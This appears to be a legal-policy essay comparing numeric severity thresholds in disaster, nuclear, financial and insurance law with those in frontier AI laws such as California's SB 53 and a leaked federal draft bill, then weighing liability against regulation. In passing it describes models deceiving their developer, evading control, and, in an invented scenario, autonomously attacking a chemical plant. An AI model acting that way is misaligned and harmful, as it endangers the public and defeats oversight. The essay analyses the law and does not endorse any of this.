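# Numeric severity thresholds for compensation, reporting and prevention, from disaster law to frontier AI law

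## Three jobs a severity figure can do in law

Many laws set a figure for how severe an event must be to have a particular legal consequence. The figure may be a count of deaths and injuries, a sum of money, or both. Such figures have long been used in disaster relief, insurance and the regulation of dangerous industries, where officials mostly apply them after an accident to settle who pays for it or who must be told about it. Since 2025, laws on frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also used such a figure. California, New York and Illinois all set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers covered by these laws must assess and manage the risk of such harm before any occurs.

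A *severity line* is a figure written into law, in deaths, injuries or money, that separates harm with a given legal consequence from harm without it. Most severity lines have more than one *limb*, or alternative measure. The Californian line has a casualty limb (more than 50 people) and a damage limb (more than $1 billion), and meeting either is enough.

The same laws also use numbers for other purposes. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets thresholds for the computing power used to train a model (more than 10^26 operations) and for a developer's yearly revenue (more than $500 million). These determine which models and companies the law covers. They are not severity thresholds because they don't measure harm.

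A severity figure has legal effect only when a law attaches a consequence to it, and nobody can work out that consequence from the figure alone. Two American regimes, for example, use $5 million for different purposes. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the Treasury Secretary may certify an attack as terrorism only if insurers' losses exceed $5 million, and certification opens the way to federal help with those losses. Under the eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, a US federal regulation, $5 million of damage outside a nuclear plant is one of the findings on which the regulator can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", after which the operator loses some of its defences when victims sue.

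### Compensation, reporting and prevention

Both $5 million figures are *compensation triggers*, severity thresholds that determine whether anyone pays for losses and who pays. The nuclear one works indirectly, since victims must still go to court and prove their injury, its cause and its amount. The eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* sets out a third American example, the federal disaster damage indicator. Before advising the President on aid, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the cost of public assistance by the state's population and compares the result with a figure that began at $1 per person and rises with consumer prices.

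A *reporting trigger* decides whether someone must notify an authority of an event. Under the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), an accident with dangerous substances must be reported if it meets any one of many low thresholds, including a single death, six people injured on site and kept in hospital for at least a day, or €500,000 of damage outside the plant. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, and usually requires an incident to affect critical services and also pass at least two thresholds. An incident passes the client threshold, for example, if it affects more than 10% of the clients using the service or more than 100,000 of them.

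A *prevention trigger* determines which possible harms someone must act to prevent. The figure in SB 53 is a prevention trigger because it is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", and large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks.

Lawyers call a rule *ex post* if it applies after an event, to harm that has happened, and *ex ante* if it applies before any event, to harm that might happen. Compensation and reporting triggers are ex post, and prevention triggers are ex ante. The distinction is slightly blurred in the nuclear case, where the regulator may count damage that "will probably" follow as well as damage already done. But the release has occurred by then, and the regulator has to forecast only its effects.

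One figure can also do two of these jobs at once. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and one kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. For that kind, the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds also trigger reporting. The other kinds do not depend on a count of 50. Two require only a death or bodily injury, and one, which concerns a model deceiving its developer, requires no injury.

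Readers who overlook which job a figure does can easily compare figures that are not comparable. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten real AI incidents through a set of escalation criteria and drew lessons for existing law. They criticise the Californian figures for leaving a gap at moderate severity, and present the European financial thresholds as a more graduated model. Their example is a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both limbs of the Californian threshold. This is a reasonable criticism of the reporting rules, and the kinds of incident that need only a bodily injury would probably not cover the breach either. It is a weaker criticism of the figure in general, because the Californian and European figures trigger such different duties that it would be odd if both began at the same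 level of harm. A bank that crosses a European threshold has to send its supervisor a report, whereas a developer that identifies a risk above the Californian line has to assess it, mitigate it and review those mitigations before deploying the model.

When American nuclear regulators wrote the criteria for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence in 1968, they chose not to reuse the numerical radiation limits in their safety rules, because those limits "were arrived at with other purposes in mind". A safety limit has a wide margin built into it, so a release somewhat above the limit is a cause for concern but would not be expected to do substantial injury. If the regulators had used that limit as the line for compensation, the special rules for victims would have applied after releases that had hurt nobody. They also warned against reading the new discharge criteria as safety limits, writing that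 those values do not mark "a level at which some type of protective action is indicated".

That is good evidence that a figure chosen for one job works badly in another. It does not settle whether a threshold that works well for sorting accidents could also sort risks if it used a suitable figure.

### One chemical release under three regimes

In an invented accident, an explosion at a chemical plant in Illinois sends a cloud of toxic gas across the neighbouring streets. Twelve people die and nobody else is seriously injured. The damage comes to $60 million, of which $40 million is uninsured public cost (emergency crews, a contaminated waterworks, a school that needs rebuilding) and $20 million is damage to the plant.

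If the plant were in Belgium, the authorities would have to notify the European Commission after the first of the twelve deaths, because a single death is enough under the European Union directive. The damage would also be enough, whether on the site or outside it. The release is far above the reporting threshold.

In the Illinois case, the governor asks for federal disaster aid. The state's threshold for the storms of August 2026 was $24.9 million, or $1.94 per resident, according to Szalinski (2026), in *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold*. The rate rose to $2.01 on 1 October, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), which would put the Illinois threshold at roughly $25.8 million. The release exceeds it, with $40 million of public cost. If the plant instead bore $40 million and the public $20 million, the release would fall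 below the threshold, even though the deaths and the $60 million total would be the same. FEMA's indicator measures strain on public budgets, so it excludes both a private company's losses and the twelve deaths.

Being above this line does not entitle a state to payment either, because the indicator only informs a recommendation to the President. Szalinski reports that FEMA turned Illinois down after the August storms without explaining why, although the state counted $27.6 million in damage.

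To apply the prevention trigger, suppose that a frontier model caused the explosion by attacking the plant's control system over the internet with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the routes to harm listed in California's SB 53. Twelve deaths are well below the law's casualty threshold, and $60 million is 6% of its damage threshold. A risk of this release and nothing worse would therefore not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the law's duties to assess and mitigate such risks would not apply.

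The same release is far above one threshold, above or below a second depending on who bears the cost, and far below a third. The results differ because the thresholds are used to decide different things: whether the EU should be told of the accident, whether Illinois can cover the cost, and whether harm on this scale is the kind that AI developers must plan against. A release can be below California's threshold and still be a serious accident, as this one, which killed twelve people, plainly was.

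An event can meet one of a statute's thresholds but not another. If a bomber had destroyed the plant to coerce the government, and commercial insurers had covered the whole $60 million, the losses would have been large enough for the Treasury Secretary to certify the attack as terrorism. But the U.S. Treasury would have paid nothing, because federal payments begin only when insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.

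FEMA and the Belgian authorities would apply their thresholds to the release itself. In the Californian case, the developer has to apply its threshold earlier, to the risk that its model might attack a chemical plant, before there is any release or death toll. Perhaps the wind was blowing away from the town that night, and the same attack by the same model would have killed three hundred people on another night. An accident below the threshold can therefore come from a risk above it, and the twelve deaths do not show whether this one did.

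### From past events to future ones

An ex post severity threshold classifies events that have happened, while an ex ante threshold classifies possible future events, most of which will never happen. Legislators and regulators have long experience with ex post thresholds but rather little with ex ante ones, and the AI laws take the kind of figure used in the former and apply it ex ante. The question is which features of a severity threshold still work when it is used this way, which work only with some addition, and which stop working.

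The move has at least one small precedent in the European financial rules, which let firms tell their supervisors about "significant cyber threats", meaning attacks that have not yet succeeded. The European Commission made this classification depend on how likely the threat would have been to cross its existing incident thresholds if it had materialised.

Seven features of a severity threshold matter for the comparison. One is whether the harm can be counted. A coroner can count the dead at the chemical plant and an assessor can price the waterworks, perhaps with some dispute over the totals, but before the explosion both figures can only be estimated. A related feature is likelihood. Applying a threshold after the event requires no probability. Before the event, a one-in-ten chance of twelve deaths falls below California's casualty threshold and a one-in-a-billion chance of fifty-one deaths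 falls above it. Only the words "foreseeable and material" in the statute prevent the second risk from being treated as more serious.

Whether harm reaches a severity threshold can depend on how incidents are counted. SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", so if two tanks explode a day apart and each explosion kills thirty people, it matters whether they count as one incident or two. Investigators can look for a common cause after the event, but a developer has to decide what would count as one incident in a hypothetical scenario.

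A release that kills twelve people may reveal a great deal about how a release could kill hundreds, so the European Union directive encourages member states to report instructive accidents and near misses that meet none of its numeric thresholds. A fifty-death threshold with no provision for smaller events could leave that information unused.

FEMA justifies the $1 million minimum in its indicator on the ground that even the least populous states can reasonably be expected to cover that much themselves. One can dispute that reason or test it against state budgets. A figure for preventing harm needs a different kind of reason, because no one's ability to pay is at issue, and it is not obvious why the right number would be fifty people rather than ten or five hundred.

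The last two features are who applies the line and what happens if they get it wrong. In the compensation regimes, a public official decides whether an event has crossed it: the Treasury Secretary, the nuclear regulator or, in effect, the President. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first assessment of its own model. The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the line is applied before or after the harm. If FEMA wrongly refuses Illinois, the state can appeal, as its governor has done over the August storms, and a late payment is still useful. If a developer wrongly places a risk below the line, it may not learn of the error until people have been killed or injured. Wrongly placing a risk above the line causes expense and delay over a harm that was never going to occur, and because nothing then happens, the error can be very hard to recognise afterwards.

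## What frontier AI laws do with the figure

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws, which use the same severity threshold, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws include the threshold in their definitions of "catastrophic risk", so how strict the threshold is depends on the definition's other conditions and on the duties that refer to catastrophic risk.

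### The Californian definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the severity threshold in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes on its own, or evading control. Almost every phrase narrows the definition, and some probably narrow it more than the threshold does.

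The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". The words exclude unforeseeable events and negligible chances, but the Act gives no probability below which a chance is negligible. The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and deployment means making it available to outsiders. A model kept inside the company can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, for example because staff use it or someone might steal it.

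"Materially contribute" means the model need not be the only or main cause of the harm. If a terrorist group releases a nerve agent that it made with a model's expert help, the attack can still fall within the definition even though the group is guilty of it.

The casualty limb counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so 50 deaths with no other injuries fall short of a threshold that 51 serious injuries would meet. The Act does not define a serious injury. The damage limb covers intangible as well as tangible property, which should include stolen data and stolen money, but it excludes any fall in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment and takes $5 billion off the victim's market value, only the $200 million counts. Lost wages and lost trade are also hard to describe as damage to property. The limbs do not combine, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900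 million of damage meets neither.

The list of things the model must have done also has gaps. Help with a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, but it counts even if a human is in charge throughout. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the same condition applies to acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. In the invented attack on the Illinois chemical plant, the model worked alone. If a human hacker had steered it step by step, the attack would have fallen outside this part of the definition even if it had killed three hundred people. Legislators may not have intended that, since the Act's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers and mention "malicious uses" as a source of them. Evading the control of the developer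 or user is the broadest item, because the Act sets no conditions on what the model does after it escapes.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A model therefore adds no catastrophic risk by repeating a textbook's account of a toxin, but a developer cannot use this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This third exclusion seems to add nothing to the main clause.

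### The duties that refer to it

The weakest use of the figure is to set the scope of an assessment. Large developers must publish a framework, but it need cover only catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the security of its unreleased models, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents.

Another of the ten is how the company defines its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company cannot directly test whether a model will cause more than fifty deaths, but it can test whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and treat success as a sign that harm above the statutory figure is possible. Such a threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards, is usually called a capability threshold. The Act lets the company choose where to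 set it.

The figure also determines what the company must disclose. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The Act exempts these internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them. Neither duty covers risks below the threshold, so a company that expected its model to cause several separate accidents with twenty deaths each would not have to disclose that risk under these clauses.

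Frontier developers below the Act's revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, and, like large developers, they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a smaller one that breaks these rules.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only some of these incidents depend on the severity threshold.

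A separate chapter on whistleblowers applies the same numbers to risks from any foundation model, including those trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models. If an employee works on the risk of critical safety incidents, a frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who warned of a likely accident with twenty deaths could not rely on the "danger" ground. California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact, might still protect that employee, but it covers reports of legal violations, and a dangerous model does not necessarily violate any law.

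SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what local governments can regulate. The law overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, Los Angeles could still regulate how developers manage smaller risks.

### How far this is a duty to prevent harm

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. Suppose two companies each conclude that their new model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills hundreds of people. One company's framework commits it to withhold such a model, and the other's commits it to release the model and watch for misuse. Both companies comply with the Act if they follow their frameworks and report them honestly. The first company would break the law if it released its model, because its own framework commits it not to.

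That gives companies some reason to promise little. They can also revise a promise they regret, because the Act only requires them to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the law's damage threshold, from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These violations do not include creating a catastrophic risk or causing a catastrophe. The legislature said its aim was "to create more transparency" and declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care voluntarily.

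SB 53 requires a company to have a plan for prevention and to carry it out, but the company decides how much prevention the plan contains. A framework with no mitigation protocols would arguably not meet the Act's definition of a framework. A company that skips a safeguard it has promised violates the Act at that moment, even if no harm ever follows, which no compensation or reporting trigger could achieve.

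### The ban that New York dropped

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York legislators first passed, in June 2025, went further. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the bill listed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar prohibition.

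Under that clause, the company that released its model with a 1% chance of hundreds of deaths could not have defended itself by pointing to its framework. New York's attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable regardless of what the company had planned, and a court, not the developer, would have had the final say on how much risk was too much. This would have been uncomfortable for developers, because "unreasonable", like "material", doesn't specify a number, and a developer might have learned its meaning only after the release.

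New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026. It drops the ban on deployment and follows the Californian model, with the same severity threshold. Summaries from December 2025 that give New York's threshold as 100 people describe the earlier version. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law, SB 315, in July 2026.

New York's revision lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50, which alone would have made the law stricter, but it also removed the law's power to block deployment. The June text could have kept a model off the market because of a substantial risk of a thousand deaths. Under the final text, the developer must assess and disclose such a risk, and may then deploy the model if its own framework allows it.

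### A condition for stopping a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give the Californian figure a much stronger role. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above that figure from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order. A halt would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

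| Text | Severity line | Likelihood required | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Foreseeable and material | Developer must assess, plan and disclose |
| New York, June 2025 text (replaced) | At least 100 people or at least $1 billion | Unreasonable | Developer may not deploy the model |
| New York final text and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | Foreseeable and material | Developer must assess, plan and disclose |
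| Anthropic draft (2026) | As in California | Foreseeable and imminent | Court may halt the model if Commerce petitions |

The conditions around the number are tighter than California's. The list no longer includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, or crimes that a model might commit on its own. The larger change is from "material" to "imminent". Imminence suits a trench that is about to collapse on the people working in it better than it suits a newly trained model, because the model's harm may depend on a user who has not yet appeared and may come months after release. A court could decide that a model which can help make a pathogen is an imminent danger from its first day on sale, or only once somebody starts to use it for that purpose. Anthropic's own policy framework, published four months earlier, had a looser test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments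 to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would let governments block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

### Forty-nine deaths and $999 million

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the severity threshold, remarking that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". If the draft follows the Californian wording, exactly fifty deaths and exactly $1 billion of damage would not meet the threshold either.

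This is a weak objection to where the threshold is set. The court would be judging a model before any harm occurred, and a model that could kill 49 people could usually kill 51. Nobody can forecast a death toll precisely enough for that difference to decide a case.

The objection is stronger for harm spread across many moderate incidents. A model that broke into thirty mid-sized companies and destroyed $50 million of property at each would cause $1.5 billion of damage without exceeding the threshold in any single attack, unless a court treated the attacks as one incident. Other harms are limited by the number of people exposed. An attack on the life-support equipment of one small hospital might endanger thirty patients but could never endanger sixty.

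Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that it did not absolve companies of liability, and that it did not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. On this argument, other laws still cover an incident that causes forty-nine deaths. But he added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

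That answer is sound for SB 53. The Act adds its duties to those under other law and leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged, so the figure sets only where the extra duties begin. If a model's attack on a chemical plant killed twelve people, their families could still sue, and any regulator that had power over the developer before SB 53 would still have it.

The Anthropic draft would also take powers away. TechSpot reports that no US department, agency or office other than Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Commerce could seek a halt only above the severity threshold. If officials had good evidence that a model was about to cause an accident with forty deaths, which is below the threshold, Commerce could not use the new procedure and no other agency could suspend the model. An agency might still be able to act against a product that contained the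 model, such as a medical device, but that is a narrower power than stopping the model.

Cimino named some tools that would remain. The draft would preserve state common law on liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful because victims can sue for damages, but it does not allow anyone to stop a model before the harm. He also said that the new power would not replace export controls or other national security authorities. Export controls have already stopped a model once. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the Commerce Department's 2026 decision to impose them on Anthropic's Fable model amounted in practice to a mandate to withdraw public access entirely. No count of deaths or dollars limited that decision. But export controls are meant to govern what goes abroad, and an official would have to interpret them very broadly to use them against a model that might kill forty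 people in Ohio.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic's draft would also override state laws, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not those on child safety. The main rival bill in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would override the same frontier laws. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, concludes that court orders against frontier models would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

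If that restriction on the states does extend only to catastrophic risk, a state court could halt a model because it might kill twenty people, but not because it might kill two hundred. A developer resisting the order would then want to prove that its model was more dangerous than the state had alleged. At the federal level, the same developer would argue the opposite, because Commerce cannot act on a risk below the threshold. The drafters presumably did not want either argument, and a court might well refuse to read the text so literally.

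So the reply about other law holds for compensation, but it fails for most attempts to stop a model before it does moderate harm. The draft as reported combines a high threshold with a single agency responsible for suspending models, and the fault is more in that combination than in the number. Cimino defended a demanding test because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse. This reasonable argument for a high threshold would be persuasive if other authorities kept their own powers over smaller risks. Giving one agency sole responsibility for suspending models is also reasonable, because it spares developers conflicting orders, but that agency then needs to be able to act on smaller risks too.

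Mowshowitz rejects even the first half of that defence. He argues that some mistakes with frontier models are irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down at once and argue about it in court later. He thinks the figures were always a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher.

If so, the parties reached that compromise over a disclosure law. A threshold set somewhat too high in SB 53 leaves some risks out of a published summary, though the company may well have studied them anyway because the same capabilities can cause larger harm. An equal error in the draft would leave the government unable to halt the model. The nuclear regulators of 1968 declined to reuse their own radiation limits for a different purpose, and it is hard to see why a disclosure threshold would transfer more safely to a power to halt models.

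Anthropic has since backed away from parts of the text. Stanciuc reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state law, and Cimino said states should keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that in December 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the document, that his staff had gone beyond their task in writing it, and that its language on overriding state law was too broad. He also said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

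Most of these corrections concern who else may act, and only Cimino's remark about re-evaluating thresholds concerns the figure. It may be more useful to settle who else may act before changing the figure. If a new draft left other federal agencies and the states free to act on smaller risks, the threshold of 50 people and $1 billion would again mark only where one additional power begins, and the complaint about forty-nine deaths would be much weaker. If the threshold were instead lowered to ten people and the bar on everyone else remained, no federal agency could suspend a model over a risk of nine deaths.

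## Why very large harms move the law from payment to prevention

People injured by a frontier model can already sue its developer, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. According to the economics of accident law, the threat of a lawsuit becomes less effective once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. This is a better justification for laws that make developers plan against very large harms than size alone, because larger harms also lead to larger damages.

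### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The standard account comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared making injurers pay for harm with imposing safety rules on them beforehand. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

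A company usually understands its own plant better than an inspector does, which is a reason to prefer liability. If the company has to pay for accidents, it will choose precautions that suit the plant. An inspector who cannot tell safer plants from more dangerous ones must hold them all to one standard, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But the state sometimes knows more about a danger. Although an AI developer knows best what its model can do, an intelligence service may know better who is trying to make a pathogen with it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that regulation can then make up for companies taking too little care when they underestimate a danger.

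Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts examine only the cases in which something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, used the example of restaurant sprinklers that cost $2,000 and cut the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under liability, restaurants install sprinklers because they fear a lawsuit, and a court checks only the 1% that still have a fire, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant. In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman framed this as a choice between monitoring an input to safety, as an inspector does, and monitoring the output, as a court does.

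This saving matters much less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and the potential harm is so large that even an expensive audit would cost little by comparison.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes or might escape a lawsuit, because the company then expects to pay for less than the full harm. Companies often escape lawsuits over health and environmental damage, which can be hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law was broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

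### A company worth less than the harm it could do

An injurer is *judgment-proof* if it could not pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. The same can be true of a large company. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million of assets, deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

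Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, is $500 million a year. The company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and removes the risk entirely would leave society $400 million a year better off. But it would cost the company $50 million a year more than it saved, so a company that cared only about money would not take it.

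Concern for its reputation would not change the company's decision. A catastrophe might well destroy the business even without a lawsuit, but the owners' combined losses from lawsuits and reputational damage could not exceed their $50 billion.

Under strict liability an injurer pays however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability. Suppose a different precaution costs $40 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability it would save the company only $25 million, half of its expected liability, so the company would refuse it. Under negligence it would save the full $50 million, provided a court accepted it as adequate care, so the company would take it. The company would still refuse to spend $100 million under either rule, because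 that is more than its expected liability.

The company would not insure itself voluntarily either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $500 million a year, and $450 million of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on other people.

### Liability and regulation together

Most dangerous industries face both safety rules and lawsuits, and Shavell's 1983 model shows when the combination helps. In the model, a company spends *x* on care and has a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. If the company has assets *y* and victims would sue with probability *q*, it instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, because it pays only if someone sues and never pays more than it owns. The regulator knows how harm varies across companies but not how much harm an accident at a particular company would do. Without lawsuits, the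 regulator would require every company to take the level of care that suits one whose accident would do average harm.

When regulation and liability both apply, each company takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that the threat of lawsuits induces, whichever is higher. The regulator can then lower the standard a little, which saves the safer companies money on care they did not need. The more dangerous companies stay as careful as before because they fear lawsuits.

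This works only if the companies have enough assets at stake. If every developer were worth $50 billion and could do several hundred billion dollars of harm, the threat of a lawsuit would never lead any of them to take more precautions than a well-chosen standard requires. The regulator should then set the standard as though liability did not exist.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found that a safety standard should be lower when liability accompanies it than when it stands alone, and they did so without assuming that anyone goes bankrupt. An earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), considers a company that is unsure how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes accidents less costly and improves the company's chance of winning in court. If courts are very unpredictable, a little more care barely improves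 that chance, and the company takes too little care. A safety standard can correct this even if it is set below the ideal level of care, because liability still provides some of the incentive. Their example of such uncertainty was genetic engineering, and frontier AI seems at least as uncertain.

Both results could be used to defend light regulation such as SB 53, on the ground that lawsuits will partly make up for what it leaves out. That defence is reasonable for harm a developer could pay for, but weak for catastrophes whose damages would be several times what the company is worth.

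### $50 billion or $1 billion

If the reason for prevention duties is that injurers cannot pay, the duties should begin where harm exceeds the injurer's assets. For the company in the example, that is $50 billion, or fifty times the damage threshold in the state laws. A $1 billion loss would take 2% of its assets. If victims were sure to sue and win, a 0.1% annual chance of that loss would give the company an expected liability of $1 million a year, equal to the expected harm to society. Harm at the casualty threshold would not bankrupt the company either. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 51 deaths would cost it $510 million.

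A $1 billion judgment could bankrupt a company whose revenue was just above SB 53's $500 million threshold. So $1 billion is a fairly good estimate of what the smallest of the large developers couldn't pay, but a poor one for the richest. A threshold based on ability to pay would have to differ between companies and change with their finances.

There are other reasons to start prevention duties well below $50 billion. Victims may struggle to prove that a model contributed to an attack, which weakens liability for harm of any size. A model that could cause $1 billion of damage might be able to cause far more. And compensation does not bring anyone back to life, even if the prospect of paying it gives the company the right incentive. These are reasonable arguments for a threshold lower than the company's assets, but they do not justify $1 billion in particular.

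### Making liability reach further

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed using punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to hold companies liable for risking harms too large to pay for. Courts would award them in cases of smaller harm where the company had also risked a catastrophe, so that it would pay for that risk while it still could. Courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would remove that requirement.

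Suppose the same flaw in the developer's model also has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $100 million accident. Ordinary liability leaves $450 million of expected catastrophic harm unpaid each year. To recover that sum through these smaller accidents, which happen on average once in twenty years, a court would have to add $9 billion to each award. The company could pay that, and removing the flaw would then be worth $505 million a year to the company, the same as to society. The company would therefore have a clear reason to take the $100 million precaution, without any numeric definition of catastrophe in the law.

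The proposal depends on smaller accidents being reasonably common. If their yearly chance were 0.5% instead of 5%, the award would have to be $90 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. Some catastrophes might happen without any smaller accidents first. For example, a plot to make a pathogen with a model's help might fail without hurting anyone or succeed and kill thousands.

The $9 billion award would also be ninety times the victims' loss, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. It would give the company a strong motive to hide small accidents, or to prevent them with a fix that did not make the catastrophe less likely. Courts would need to reserve such awards for accidents that shared a cause with the larger risk.

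Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that had not happened. Liability is attractive partly because the state normally doesn't have to make that forecast. The court would, however, have a real accident to study, which a regulator does not have before a model's release.

Compulsory insurance is a more familiar remedy. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that it can improve decisions about whether to undertake a dangerous activity and how much care to take. The insurance need not cover the whole harm. In the example, the $100 million precaution pays for itself once the company and its insurer together stand to lose more than $100 billion, because 0.1% of that is $100 million. The company has $50 billion of its own at stake, so cover of a little over $50 billion would be enough.

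An insurer that can verify a precaution can lower the premium for a company that takes it. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium stays the same either way, and the company may have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Shavell's 1986 example was an insurer that could not tell how well a nuclear company trained its operators. An AI insurer would have a similar problem with a developer's internal security, and perhaps a worse one with a new model whose abilities even the developer did not fully understand.

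He also warned that insurance requirements can keep out companies with few assets even when their work would be worthwhile. Enough cover may also not be available at any price. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. An accident could still cause losses above that cap, and those losses would be uninsured.

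Insurers would still have to judge risks in advance to set a price, so requiring insurance would transfer part of that judgment from a public authority to a company with its own money at stake. A legislature would still have to decide how much cover to require, and that figure would depend on possible losses and available insurance rather than on what counts as a catastrophe.

### The dispute over SB 1047

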